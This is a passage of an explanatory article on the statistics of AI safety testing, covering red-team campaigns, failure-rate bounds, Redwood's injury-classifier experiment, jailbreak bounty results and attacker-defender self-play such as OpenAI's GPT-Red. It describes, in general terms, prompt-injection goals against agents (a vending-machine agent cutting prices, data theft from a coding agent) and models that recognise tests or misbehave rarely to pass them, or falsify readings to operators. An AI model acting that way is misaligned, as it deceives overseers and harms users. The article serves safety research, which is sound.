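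| q1 | q0 | Chance that the system is unsafe after one clean campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 18% |

Assuming a high rate of false alarms as a precaution can make a true alarm easier to dismiss. James Smith, one of the three statisticians who wrote about the contrast agent, had a newborn daughter who tested positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. About 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative before her. If the false alarm rate were at the limit that the rule of three allows, the chance that she had the disorder would be under 2%. Winkler and colleagues used their best estimate of the rate instead and put the chance at about 5%. A developer whose oracle flags its first transcript after thousands of harmless ones faces the same choice between the upper limit and a best estimate, and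 using the upper limit would make a real catastrophe easier to dismiss.

### Counting campaigns

Kaur counts a red teamer's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts, because the red teamer chooses each prompt in light of the last reply. If the first idea was a poor one, the next 99 prompts may all be variations on it. After 100 trials without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%, but after only one, the exact formula allows a rate of up to 95%. A new campaign counts as a second trial only if it uses a different person or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

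Two clean campaigns of this kind would be strong evidence that a system is safe. In the example with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, the second red team would catch 18 of the 20 unsafe systems that the first missed. Only 2 (0.3%) of the 650 systems that passed both campaigns would be unsafe.

This calculation assumes that the second red team's misses are independent of the first's. Suppose the first team missed those 20 systems because their failures are of a kind that nobody thinks to look for. Then the second team misses all 20 as well, and 3% of the systems that pass both campaigns are unsafe, ten times the calculated share.

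Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing each output by a vote among the versions. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, some failures are probably hard for every red team to find, especially if the teams share training, tools or an AI model.

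### Measuring q1 with a positive control

A developer can't estimate q1 from a clean result, because a red team that never finds anything would produce the same result as a perfectly safe system. To estimate q1, the developer needs a positive control, a system known to have the failure. In the kitchen example, this could be a robot that the developer has deliberately trained to put newspapers on electric heaters. The red team searches such systems without knowing what is wrong with them, and the share in which it finds the failure is an estimate of q1. Kaur notes that AI laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report how often their testers find the failure.

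The estimate is itself uncertain. If a red team finds the planted failure in 10 out of 10 controls, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. With q1 at 0.74 and q0 at 0.1, a clean campaign would lower a 20% prior to 6.7%, not 2.7%.

The control also has to resemble the failure the developer fears. A robot trained to misbehave near heaters may do so in every kitchen with a heater, while a naturally occurring failure might need a particular heater, a particular request and a tired owner. The real system may also recognise tests and behave well during them, which the control may not have learned to do. In either case, the q1 measured on the control is too high for the real system.

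Measuring q0 is harder still, because it requires systems the developer already knows to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q0 when nobody can estimate it. This may give the clean result less weight than it deserves, so any error is on the cautious side.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Red teams usually find some failures, and the developer then wants to know how many kinds they have missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they haven't caught. A method published in 1953 by the statistician I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next insect will belong to a new species. That chance is about s/n, where n is the number of insects caught and s is the number of species caught exactly once.

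To see why, imagine the n insects arrived in random order. The last one was new when it arrived if no other insect in the sample belongs to its species. Each insect is equally likely to have come last, so the chance that the last one was new is s/n. The next insect has the same chance of being new, or slightly less, because it could match one more earlier insect.

Suppose testers watch 10,000 ordinary sessions with the kitchen robot and record 200 failures, 12 of which are of a kind seen only once. The chance that the next session brings a new kind of failure is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. If every kind had turned up many times, the developer would have some reason to think that the list of kinds was nearly complete.

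Böhme (2018) applied this method to fuzzing in *STADS*. A fuzzer is a program that feeds other software many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme ran one on a widely used image library for a week and treated each distinct path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, there were 447 paths that only one input had taken, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had caused a crash. Since Böhme counted any crash as a new species, this chance was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

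If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a tighter limit for crashes alone, about 2.4 in 100 million. But the Good-Turing method also works after failures have appeared, and it measures how much of the system's behaviour is still unexplored.

In fact the inputs were not independent. The fuzzer builds on inputs that have already taken new paths through the program, much as a red team builds on its successes. Böhme found that the estimates still worked fairly well on six programs, and better as testing went on, but forecasts could miss a sudden advance. Ten minutes into one run, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. A related formula overestimated what was left to find. After 12 hours it implied that about 1,430 paths were still undiscovered, but the fuzzer found fewer than 450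 more in the rest of the week. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking how reliable such estimates are, since testers use them to decide when to stop.

A fuzzer's inputs also differ from what people do with a program. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) estimate that probability by applying s/n to the defects users run into during a trial release. They describe the result as a conservative upper bound, which is true on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3%, while the true share of encounters due to undiscovered defects was 27.7%.

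The estimate for a single trial release is much less dependable. It was at least as high as the true figure in 53% of the simulated trials, so a developer who took it as a guarantee would have been wrong almost half the time. With 100 encounters, it was high enough in 89% of trials. Every encounter in the simulation involved a defect, so the estimate and the true figure are both shares of failures. As shares of all uses, they would be lower if most uses went well.

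The estimate is also zero whenever no kind of failure has appeared exactly once. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million uses, 100,000 observed uses will probably contain neither the catastrophe nor any sign of it. By then the common failures may all have appeared dozens of times, which would make s/n zero. By the rule of three, any single kind of failure that has not yet appeared could still have a rate as high as 3 in 100,000.

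### Clusters, shifts and repairs

All these calculations treat the tests as independent draws from the situations the system will meet. Benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will tend to refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. In Kaur's example, each family has 25 prompts and ρ is 0.1, so the divisor is 3.4. A benchmark of 520 prompts then counts as about 153 independent ones, and the limit after a clean run rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. If the prompts came from 20 templates and each template always gave the same result, the benchmark would count as only 20 tests, and the limit would be 14%.

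A developer's report can hide how often a model gives harmful responses. Anthropic tested its model Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this gives a range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of dangerous prompts, but not for the share of harmful responses, which is what matters to users. The four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, and Anthropic did not report how many.

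No such correction works for distribution shift, since even a million clean tests in kitchens without electric heaters put no limit on how often the robot fails in kitchens that have them. Kaur compared prompts from two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. The benchmarks can still be useful, because their designers wanted the prompts to resemble attacks rather than ordinary conversation. But nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with. Also, an attacker who knows of one prompt that works will not choose prompts at random.

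Repair causes a different problem, because the earlier tests were run on the system before it was changed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. To be confident that the repaired program is at least as reliable as before, the developer has to run it for a long time without failure. Christiano's training game follows this rule by resetting the counter to zero after each catastrophe.

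Even a counter that starts again can mislead if this happens often enough. Suppose the robot fails in 0.3% of games and retraining never improves it. Each attempt at 1,000 clean games in a row has a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%, so a developer who keeps going until the counter reaches 1,000 will probably release a robot no safer than the first. The developer can guard against this by running a fresh set of tests after training has ended and reporting the result whatever it is.

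Counts of the different kinds of failure also go out of date when the software changes. If the robot gets stuck at the door of every third kitchen, testers will see this failure so often that it contributes nothing to s/n. Once the developer fixes it, the robot will enter those kitchens for the first time and may meet stoves unlike any it has seen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore treat their estimate as valid only for the version of the software that produced the counts.

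### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Engineers reached these limits decades before chatbots were red-teamed. Aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in some aircraft systems, and designers wanted software to control those systems. Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test whether software met that standard. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years.

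Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how long a program that has not yet failed is likely to keep running. If an observer treats all failure rates as equally plausible at the start, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of another million. The observer would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion.

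Finding and fixing faults along the way does not save much time. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

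Butler and Finelli instead extrapolated from the failure rate of a real program, which fell as programmers removed its first six bugs. The curve they fitted implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for their ten-hour flight. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, even if the curve held that far.

Faster testing helps more. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that makes one decision a month could reach the same standard in 16 days if each decision took a tenth of a second to test. AI developers can likewise run many copies of a model at once in simulation. Running 10 million copies instead of 10,000 would cut the 114-year wait to about six weeks.

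Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheap computers had made much longer tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the oracle recognises every failure. If an oracle misses one catastrophe in a hundred because it looks harmless, even a billion simulated tests will not reveal that kind of catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that testing stops being useful at some fixed failure rate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

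Some evidence of a system's reliability can come from outside the tests. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who has seen a system run for only 1,000 hours without failure can give it an even chance of running for a million hours only if they believed nearly as much at the start. In their most favourable example, the observer initially puts that chance at 46%, and the test raises it to 50%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the observer's prior belief, so that belief needs a good justification.

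A record of success with the same development method is one possible reason to believe a system is safe, but it builds up slowly. If all n systems built with a method have been safe, and the observer began with no view of the method's reliability, the chance that the next system will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. This calculation assumes that the next system is like the last ten, which is doubtful when each new AI model has abilities that earlier ones lacked. Formal proofs can also help, but they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be incomplete. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several such sources of evidence would give somewhat more confidence, but not enough to close a gap of several powers of ten.

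Good evidence that a system has no failures at all would make a bigger difference. The observer who treated all failure rates as equally plausible gave no special weight to a rate of exactly zero. An observer who starts out 80% sure that the robot has no catastrophic failures will, after 1,000 kitchens without a catastrophic failure, give it at least an 80% chance of getting through another million without one, compared with 0.1% for the first observer. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that careful design and proof are better evidence for this kind of perfection than for any particular failure rate. But developers do not write the rules that a neural network follows, so they would need some other reason to start at 80%.

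Engineers can also design a system so that nobody has to prove such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for British nuclear power stations under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was called on. If a station needed more protection, the designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

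## Experiments with human adversaries

Christiano proposed a practical trial of adversarial training with people as the adversary. Redwood Research, a newly founded AI alignment nonprofit, ran the trial, and Ziegler and colleagues published the results in 2022. The team hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed.

### The injury filter

In this trial, an injury in a story counted as a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for how likely it was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the first model wrote another. The system failed whenever a sentence containing an injury passed the classifier.

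Contractors served as the oracle, using written rules. An injury counted if it was bad enough to leave at least a bruise or a cut and was either new to the story or worse than the first three sentences had suggested. Illness and death counted too. Most people can recognise an injury in a story, but nobody can write a simple program that does so reliably. The team expected the same to be true of many real catastrophes.

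The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled passages, a tenth of which contained injuries. Three rounds of adversarial training followed:

1. Contractors wrote passages containing injuries and watched the classifier's score as they typed, trying to bring it below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and contractors labelled the paraphrases that the classifier had accepted. This added 12,514 examples, about a fifth of which contained injuries.
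3. Contractors rewrote existing passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 examples.

The adversarial examples replaced ordinary ones, so every classifier trained on the same number of passages.

The team then made the filter as strict as it could without spoiling the stories. It chose the lowest threshold at which raters still liked filtered and unfiltered sentences about equally. The final classifier rejected anything it scored above 0.18%, including about a quarter of all harmless sentences. Raters still preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Stories make this easier than most tasks, because there are many good ways to continue one. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that such a strict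 filter would probably do more damage where fewer answers are acceptable.

### Two measures of reliability

To measure failures on ordinary data, the team collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. It then adjusted for retries. If only one in ten continuations of a battle scene passes the classifier, the system will draw about ten sentences before it outputs one, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. The team therefore gave such a scene ten times the weight of one where the first sentence always passes.

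The team measured how hard failures were to find by having contractors attack the classifiers over 14 days. Each day, it randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without revealing which one. For each classifier, the team divided the total time contractors spent by the number of successful attacks. A smaller experiment measured the time per successful attack without the rewriting tool.

| Measure | Baseline | After three rounds |
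|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The time to find a failure doubled, but the failure rate on ordinary data did not measurably change. The 95% intervals for the two failure rates were 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6 per 100,000. There were only two misses to begin with, so the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

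The contractors were far better at finding failures than random testing, which would have turned up about one failure in 33,000 outputs from the baseline. A contractor without the tool needed 20 minutes to find one. The fixes also seemed to last. Later classifiers caught most of the attacks designed for earlier ones, and attacks designed for the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors. Retraining had therefore fixed some failures without introducing many new ones.

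Ziegler told Filan that the two measures loosely correspond to two ways a deceptive model could fail. The model might wait to misbehave until it saw a clear sign that it was no longer in training, and the adversaries' unusual passages represent such a sign. If it couldn't tell training from use, it might instead misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably pass testing. The failure rate on ordinary data corresponds to this second kind of failure.

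### The team's reassessment

Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the interview. The Redwood team later wrote that its first announcement had been too positive, because random failures had not become rarer.

The final classifier still missed blatant injuries. A researcher using the rewriting tool took about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a character dies suddenly and unmistakably, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The contractors' successes were usually much milder, such as an indirect hint that somebody had been hurt the day before. They were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they worked close to the borderline. Labellers disagreed on 10% of the adversarial test passages, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. The 26 minutes was therefore mostly the time needed to find a debatable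 injury.

The classifier had also learned little from the roughly 6,000 examples that people wrote or rewrote. With the threshold at 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of a held-out set of rewrites, although labellers had found injuries in most of them. The team blamed the model's small size. The extremely low threshold hid this weakness, because training only had to raise the score of an injurious example from 0.1% to 0.2% for the filter to reject it.

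The team suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier detecting signs that an adversary had edited the text. Passages rewritten word by word tend to read strangely. If the classifier became more likely to flag strange prose, contractors would need longer to write an injury that it missed, even if it was no better at recognising injuries in normal prose.

The first of the team's three proposed changes was to train on the worst failures. The team would pay contractors for examples of blatant injuries and give them better tools for producing those examples.

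The team also wanted to retrain the classifier much more often. It had updated the classifier only once while contractors were collecting examples with the final tool, and many contractors had found a simple tactic and kept using it. With frequent updates, each tactic would have stopped working in turn. Once strange prose no longer worked, contractors would have had to write passages that looked ordinary, and the classifier would have had to learn about the injuries themselves.

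The third proposal was to study catastrophes that require competence. A weak classifier can miss an injury because it misunderstands the sentence. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that would teach researchers little about alignment. The team was more worried about actions no system takes by accident, such as hacking its own data centre and showing the operators false readings. To study failures closer to these, the team suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the model that writes the stories. A weak model would then almost never fail, and a model able to describe an injury vividly should understand enough to learn not to.

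The project clearly missed its target, but the team did not consider it a proper negative result. The small model, the mild examples and the infrequent updates could all explain the outcome, so it did not show that adversarial training can't produce a reliable system. The team concluded only that researchers who make many mistakes along the way are unlikely to achieve reliability on a hard task easily.

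### Twenty rounds instead of three

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had already tried frequent retraining in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They gave crowdworkers a paragraph and asked them to write statements that either followed from it or did not, and the model had to classify each statement as one or the other. The experiment used only ten paragraphs, so the model could improve quickly, and 20 rounds of about a day each could simulate years of work on a larger task.

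One group of workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. A second group faced a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements with no model to fool. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other workers checked the labels. The share of statements that fooled the unchanging model stayed roughly constant, while the share that fooled the retrained model fell. Workers facing the retrained model wrote increasingly complex sentences, and their statements were more varied than those of the other two groups. Redwood's team hoped for a similar effect from frequent retraining.

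The researchers then tested models trained on each group's statements, using about 1,000 statements that experts had written without trying to fool any particular model. After 20 rounds, the model trained against the continually updated adversaries made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. In the first four rounds, however, the ordinary statements had worked better, so a project that stopped after three rounds could have concluded that adversarial examples were not worth the money.

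After training on about 700 statements per paragraph, the best model still got 15.6% of the test wrong, compared with 6.8% for people. On standard tests that used other texts, it did no better than the model the researchers had started with. The workers were finding fewer failures, but many remained, including on the ten paragraphs they had studied for 20 rounds.

### Larger models and different training

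Redwood's team thought a larger model would have learned more from its adversaries. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested how size and training method affect a human red team's success. At Anthropic, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get chat models to say harmful things. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four types:

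- a plain language model
- a model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model that wrote 16 replies and showed the red teamer only the two least harmful
- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people are predicted to prefer

An automated scorer rated the worst reply in each conversation. By this measure, only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The models that chose among 16 replies were hard to attack at every size, though often because they evaded the question. The example conversations made little difference, although they had worked well in earlier tests with fixed prompts.

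The red teamers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. RLHF had trained the models to score well with the same scorer that later rated them, so part of the trend in its scores may reflect that training. The human ratings were also unreliable. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The crowd also searched less widely than the number of attempts suggests. About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, and some filled in the same template repeatedly. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. In informal testing, Anthropic staff found a class of attack on the RLHF models that did not appear in the crowd's data.

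### Recent measurements of effort

More recent studies have counted attempts as well as successes. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used attacks written by another model to train a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to keep to its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, for example by asking for a secret PIN. Afterwards, 127 people attacked the original model, the hardened model, and the hardened model with a monitor that checked its answers. A program judged each result, which avoided disputes about what counted as a success. Those who broke a given system on a given type of task shared a bounty, usually $510, so participants had a reason to persist with hard tasks and to keep their methods to themselves.

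| System | Tasks on which a red teamer succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| Hardened model | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| Hardened model with monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The improvement is larger than Redwood's, and the attackers had not supplied the training attacks. But it looks smaller when measured by whether anyone on a red team succeeds. Usually 17 people attacked each combination of system and task type. If each had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. With the monitor, the figure would be 71%. The true figures are probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier tasks.

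In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared four versions of the filters that guard the company's models. Red teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, one method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. An attack counted as a serious failure if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The first version had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, or one per 53,000. The next two had about one per 113,000, and the last had one in 198,000.

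These results suggest steady progress, but only weakly, because the last version had a single failure. If it had been no more robust than the first, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one failure or none in 198,000 queries. The versions also guarded different models, and the bounties and questions changed partway through. The reported time to find a failure did not rise steadily. It averaged 27 hours for the first version's most complete jailbreaks and 33 hours for all of the third version's serious failures, while the last version's only failure took 30 hours.

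No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the third version to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of work.

The effort needed to break a model can also rise without adversarial training. Forty red teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning computation, and the model was clearly most vulnerable at the lowest level, according to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

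### What time to failure measures

If a human adversary tries s scenarios an hour and a fraction f of them make the system fail, the average time to find a failure is 1/(s × f) hours. If that time doubles, f may have halved, or the person may be working more slowly. The fraction f describes only the scenarios that this person thinks of trying.

The average time to find a failure depends mostly on the easy failures. Suppose a red team testing the kitchen robot finds three stove failures an hour, an average of one every 20 minutes, but would need 1,000 hours to think of an electric heater. If training removes half the stove failures, the average doubles to 40 minutes, though the heater is as dangerous as before. If training fixes only the heater failure, the average rises by less than half a second, although this may be the more valuable repair. If training removes every stove failure but not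 the heater failure, the average rises to 1,000 hours. Most red teams would stop long before then and report no failures.

One doubling is also small compared with the improvement needed when a failure would be catastrophic. The time one person needs to find a failure would have to double about 12 more times, from Redwood's 26 minutes, to reach a working year. Even then, a thousand people searching at once would find a failure about every two hours.

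The rule of three applies to hours as well as to tests. If a red team searches for 60 hours without finding a failure, and its chance of success per hour is constant, it can be 95% confident that its average time to find one is more than 20 hours. It can't apply that figure to other attackers, who may be faster. Redwood's tool, for example, cut the contractors' time by more than a third without any change to the classifier. OpenAI found that its automated attacker had a higher average attack success rate than human red teamers, though people may still think of kinds of attack that it would not generate.

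## Experiments with adversaries trained alongside the system

The classifier that Redwood's contractors attacked hardly ever changed, so they could keep using a tactic that worked. When the attacker is a model, developers can update both sides continually, so each trains against a changing opponent. Researchers call this co-training, or self-play.

An attacker in such a game can get stronger as its target becomes robust. In OpenAI's GPT-Red project, the largest experiment of this kind, later attackers beat nearly every saved defender more often than earlier attackers had. In other experiments the attacker stopped improving, and in one it ended up weaker than a model with no attack training. The attacker's success rate against the current target can look similar in all these cases.

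### Two explanations for a low success rate

An attacker's success rate falls if the defender improves or if the attacker gets worse. To tell which has happened, researchers can test the attacker against fixed reference models it never trained against. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *DACE* for two attackers, one trained with an existing co-training method called MAGIC and one with their own method, also called DACE. Each attacker rewrote 600 harmful requests, and a judge model counted how often the target gave a harmful answer.

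| Attacker | Success against MAGIC's defender | Success against DACE's defender | Average success against four reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5% | 10.3% | 33.5% |
| MAGIC | 3.8% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| DACE | 16.3% | 5.3% | 67.7% |

The two trained attackers have similarly low success rates against their own defenders, at 3.8% and 5.3%. However, DACE's attacker succeeds almost five times as often as MAGIC's against the reference models, where MAGIC's attacker does worse than the untrained one.

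MAGIC's attacker had been much better halfway through its training, when it succeeded 44% of the time against the reference models. Its success rate against MAGIC's defender fell from 7.7% at that point to 3.8% at the end of training. Both tests used the same defender, so the whole drop came from the attacker's decline, although a developer might have thought the defender had improved.

The untrained attacker also beat DACE's defender about twice as often as DACE's own attacker did. DACE's attacker is clearly not weak, so the defender had probably learned to resist that attacker's methods in particular. Yu and colleagues take the low success rate of DACE's attacker as evidence of a strong defence, which may also be part of the explanation.

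An attacker's success rate can stay steady while both the attacker and the defender improve. Yu and colleagues saved copies of DACE's attacker and defender during training and played every attacker against every defender. Later attackers beat each saved defender more often, and later defenders lost to each saved attacker less often. But the attacker's success rate stayed between 1.6% and 3.4% when both came from the same round.

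### When successes become too rare to learn from

Several of these experiments train the attacker with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a score of (r − m)/s, where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If every attempt fails, every r equals m, so the method sets all the scores to zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

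If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a batch of 64 contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^64.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a batch of 64 contains a success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% |

When only 0.1% of attacks succeed, about 15 batches out of 16 contain no success to learn from, so the attacker may stop improving long before the failures run out. The defender also stops learning from the attacks, because it gets the same reward every time. If people made a million attempts of this quality on a deployed system, about 1,000 would still succeed.

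Tava (2026) measured how often a group of 16 attempts was informative, meaning that it gave the attacker something to learn from, in three training runs in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Early on, about 4% of attempts succeeded and 39% of groups were informative. By the end, 40% of attempts succeeded and 89% of groups were informative. If all tasks had been equally hard, a 4% success rate would have made about half the groups informative, so the early successes must have clustered on the easier tasks.

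Tava's attacker was winning, which gave it more and more to learn from. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that the defender can dominate instead when neither side has any training, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new strategies. They gave the attacker a head start by training it alone first. The finished defender failed on 32% of one standard set of adversarial prompts without the head start and 22% with it, although results varied widely between the three runs.

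Developers can also give the attacker partial credit. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a judge model score each of the defender's replies between 0 and 1, so an attack that nearly succeeded earned more credit than one that failed completely. Another option is to let the attacker try several drafts before it submits one, as GPT-Red does.

### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. Each round of its training against the group of defenders goes as follows:

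1. The training program chooses a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete a folder.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
4. Automated checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
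5. The program inserts a valid attack in the chosen place, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
6. The program scores the attacker on whether it achieved its goal and the defender on whether it completed the user's task.
7. Training updates both models.

The attacker's and defender's scores are usually not exact opposites. If the defender ignores the attack but fails the user's task, neither side wins.

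The validity checks limit the attacker to what a real attacker could do. It can change a single tool result, such as one web page, or a few unprotected files, but not the search tool or the user's standing instructions. Ordinary programs and language models run the checks, which sometimes also enforce a format or a maximum length. In tasks where the attacker seeks harmful information, OpenAI also rejects attacks that already contain the information and only ask the defender to translate or reword it.

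In some tasks, a program decides whether the defender has broken a rule. Attackers often won these tasks by exploiting an ambiguity in the rule, so that the program recorded a failure where a person might not have. These are mistakes by the oracle, and training on them teaches the defender to satisfy the program.

GPT-Red has better access to the defender than most outsiders do. It can make only a limited number of queries, but it sometimes sees everything the defender did in response and the probability of each word in its reply. OpenAI also tested a model that had no special training as an attacker. For the same number of queries, this model succeeded more often when it revised one attack step by step than when it made independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

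OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. OpenAI describes it as the largest documented safety training run.

### Patches and new attacks

OpenAI ran smaller experiments to see how the attacker and defender affect each other, using tasks in which the attacker tries to make a model break its developer's instructions. The attacker's success rate rose when the attacker found a working strategy, dipped when the defender learned to resist it, and recovered when the attacker moved on to another. Simple attacks appeared early in training, and some stronger, more complex ones appeared only later.

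OpenAI also tested attackers against defenders, using versions of each saved at different points in training. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly all the defenders, including early ones, so they had not merely adapted to their latest opponent. But all these defenders came from the same training run, so this test is narrower than the one with four reference models. OpenAI's other evidence for GPT-Red's strength comes from tasks and systems outside its training.

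One such system was a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that another company had built. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

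The defenders improved too. Those that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than those that trained against an attacker with fixed weights, even when that attacker could revise its drafts.

### How attackers become narrow

An attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by looking for a second strategy while the first still works. OpenAI found that attackers trained against a fixed model did well mainly against that model and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. Self-play against a single defender often had the same result.

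Adding more defenders helped. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tested the attacks found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that they were tailored to each model's particular weaknesses.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this narrowing in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They had one model play both attacker and defender, and compared it with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. A language model sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks in self-play.

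Self-play did not guarantee varied attacks, though. Liu and colleagues let the self-play attacker reason privately before it wrote each attack. When they removed this step, its attacks became the least varied of all the versions they compared.

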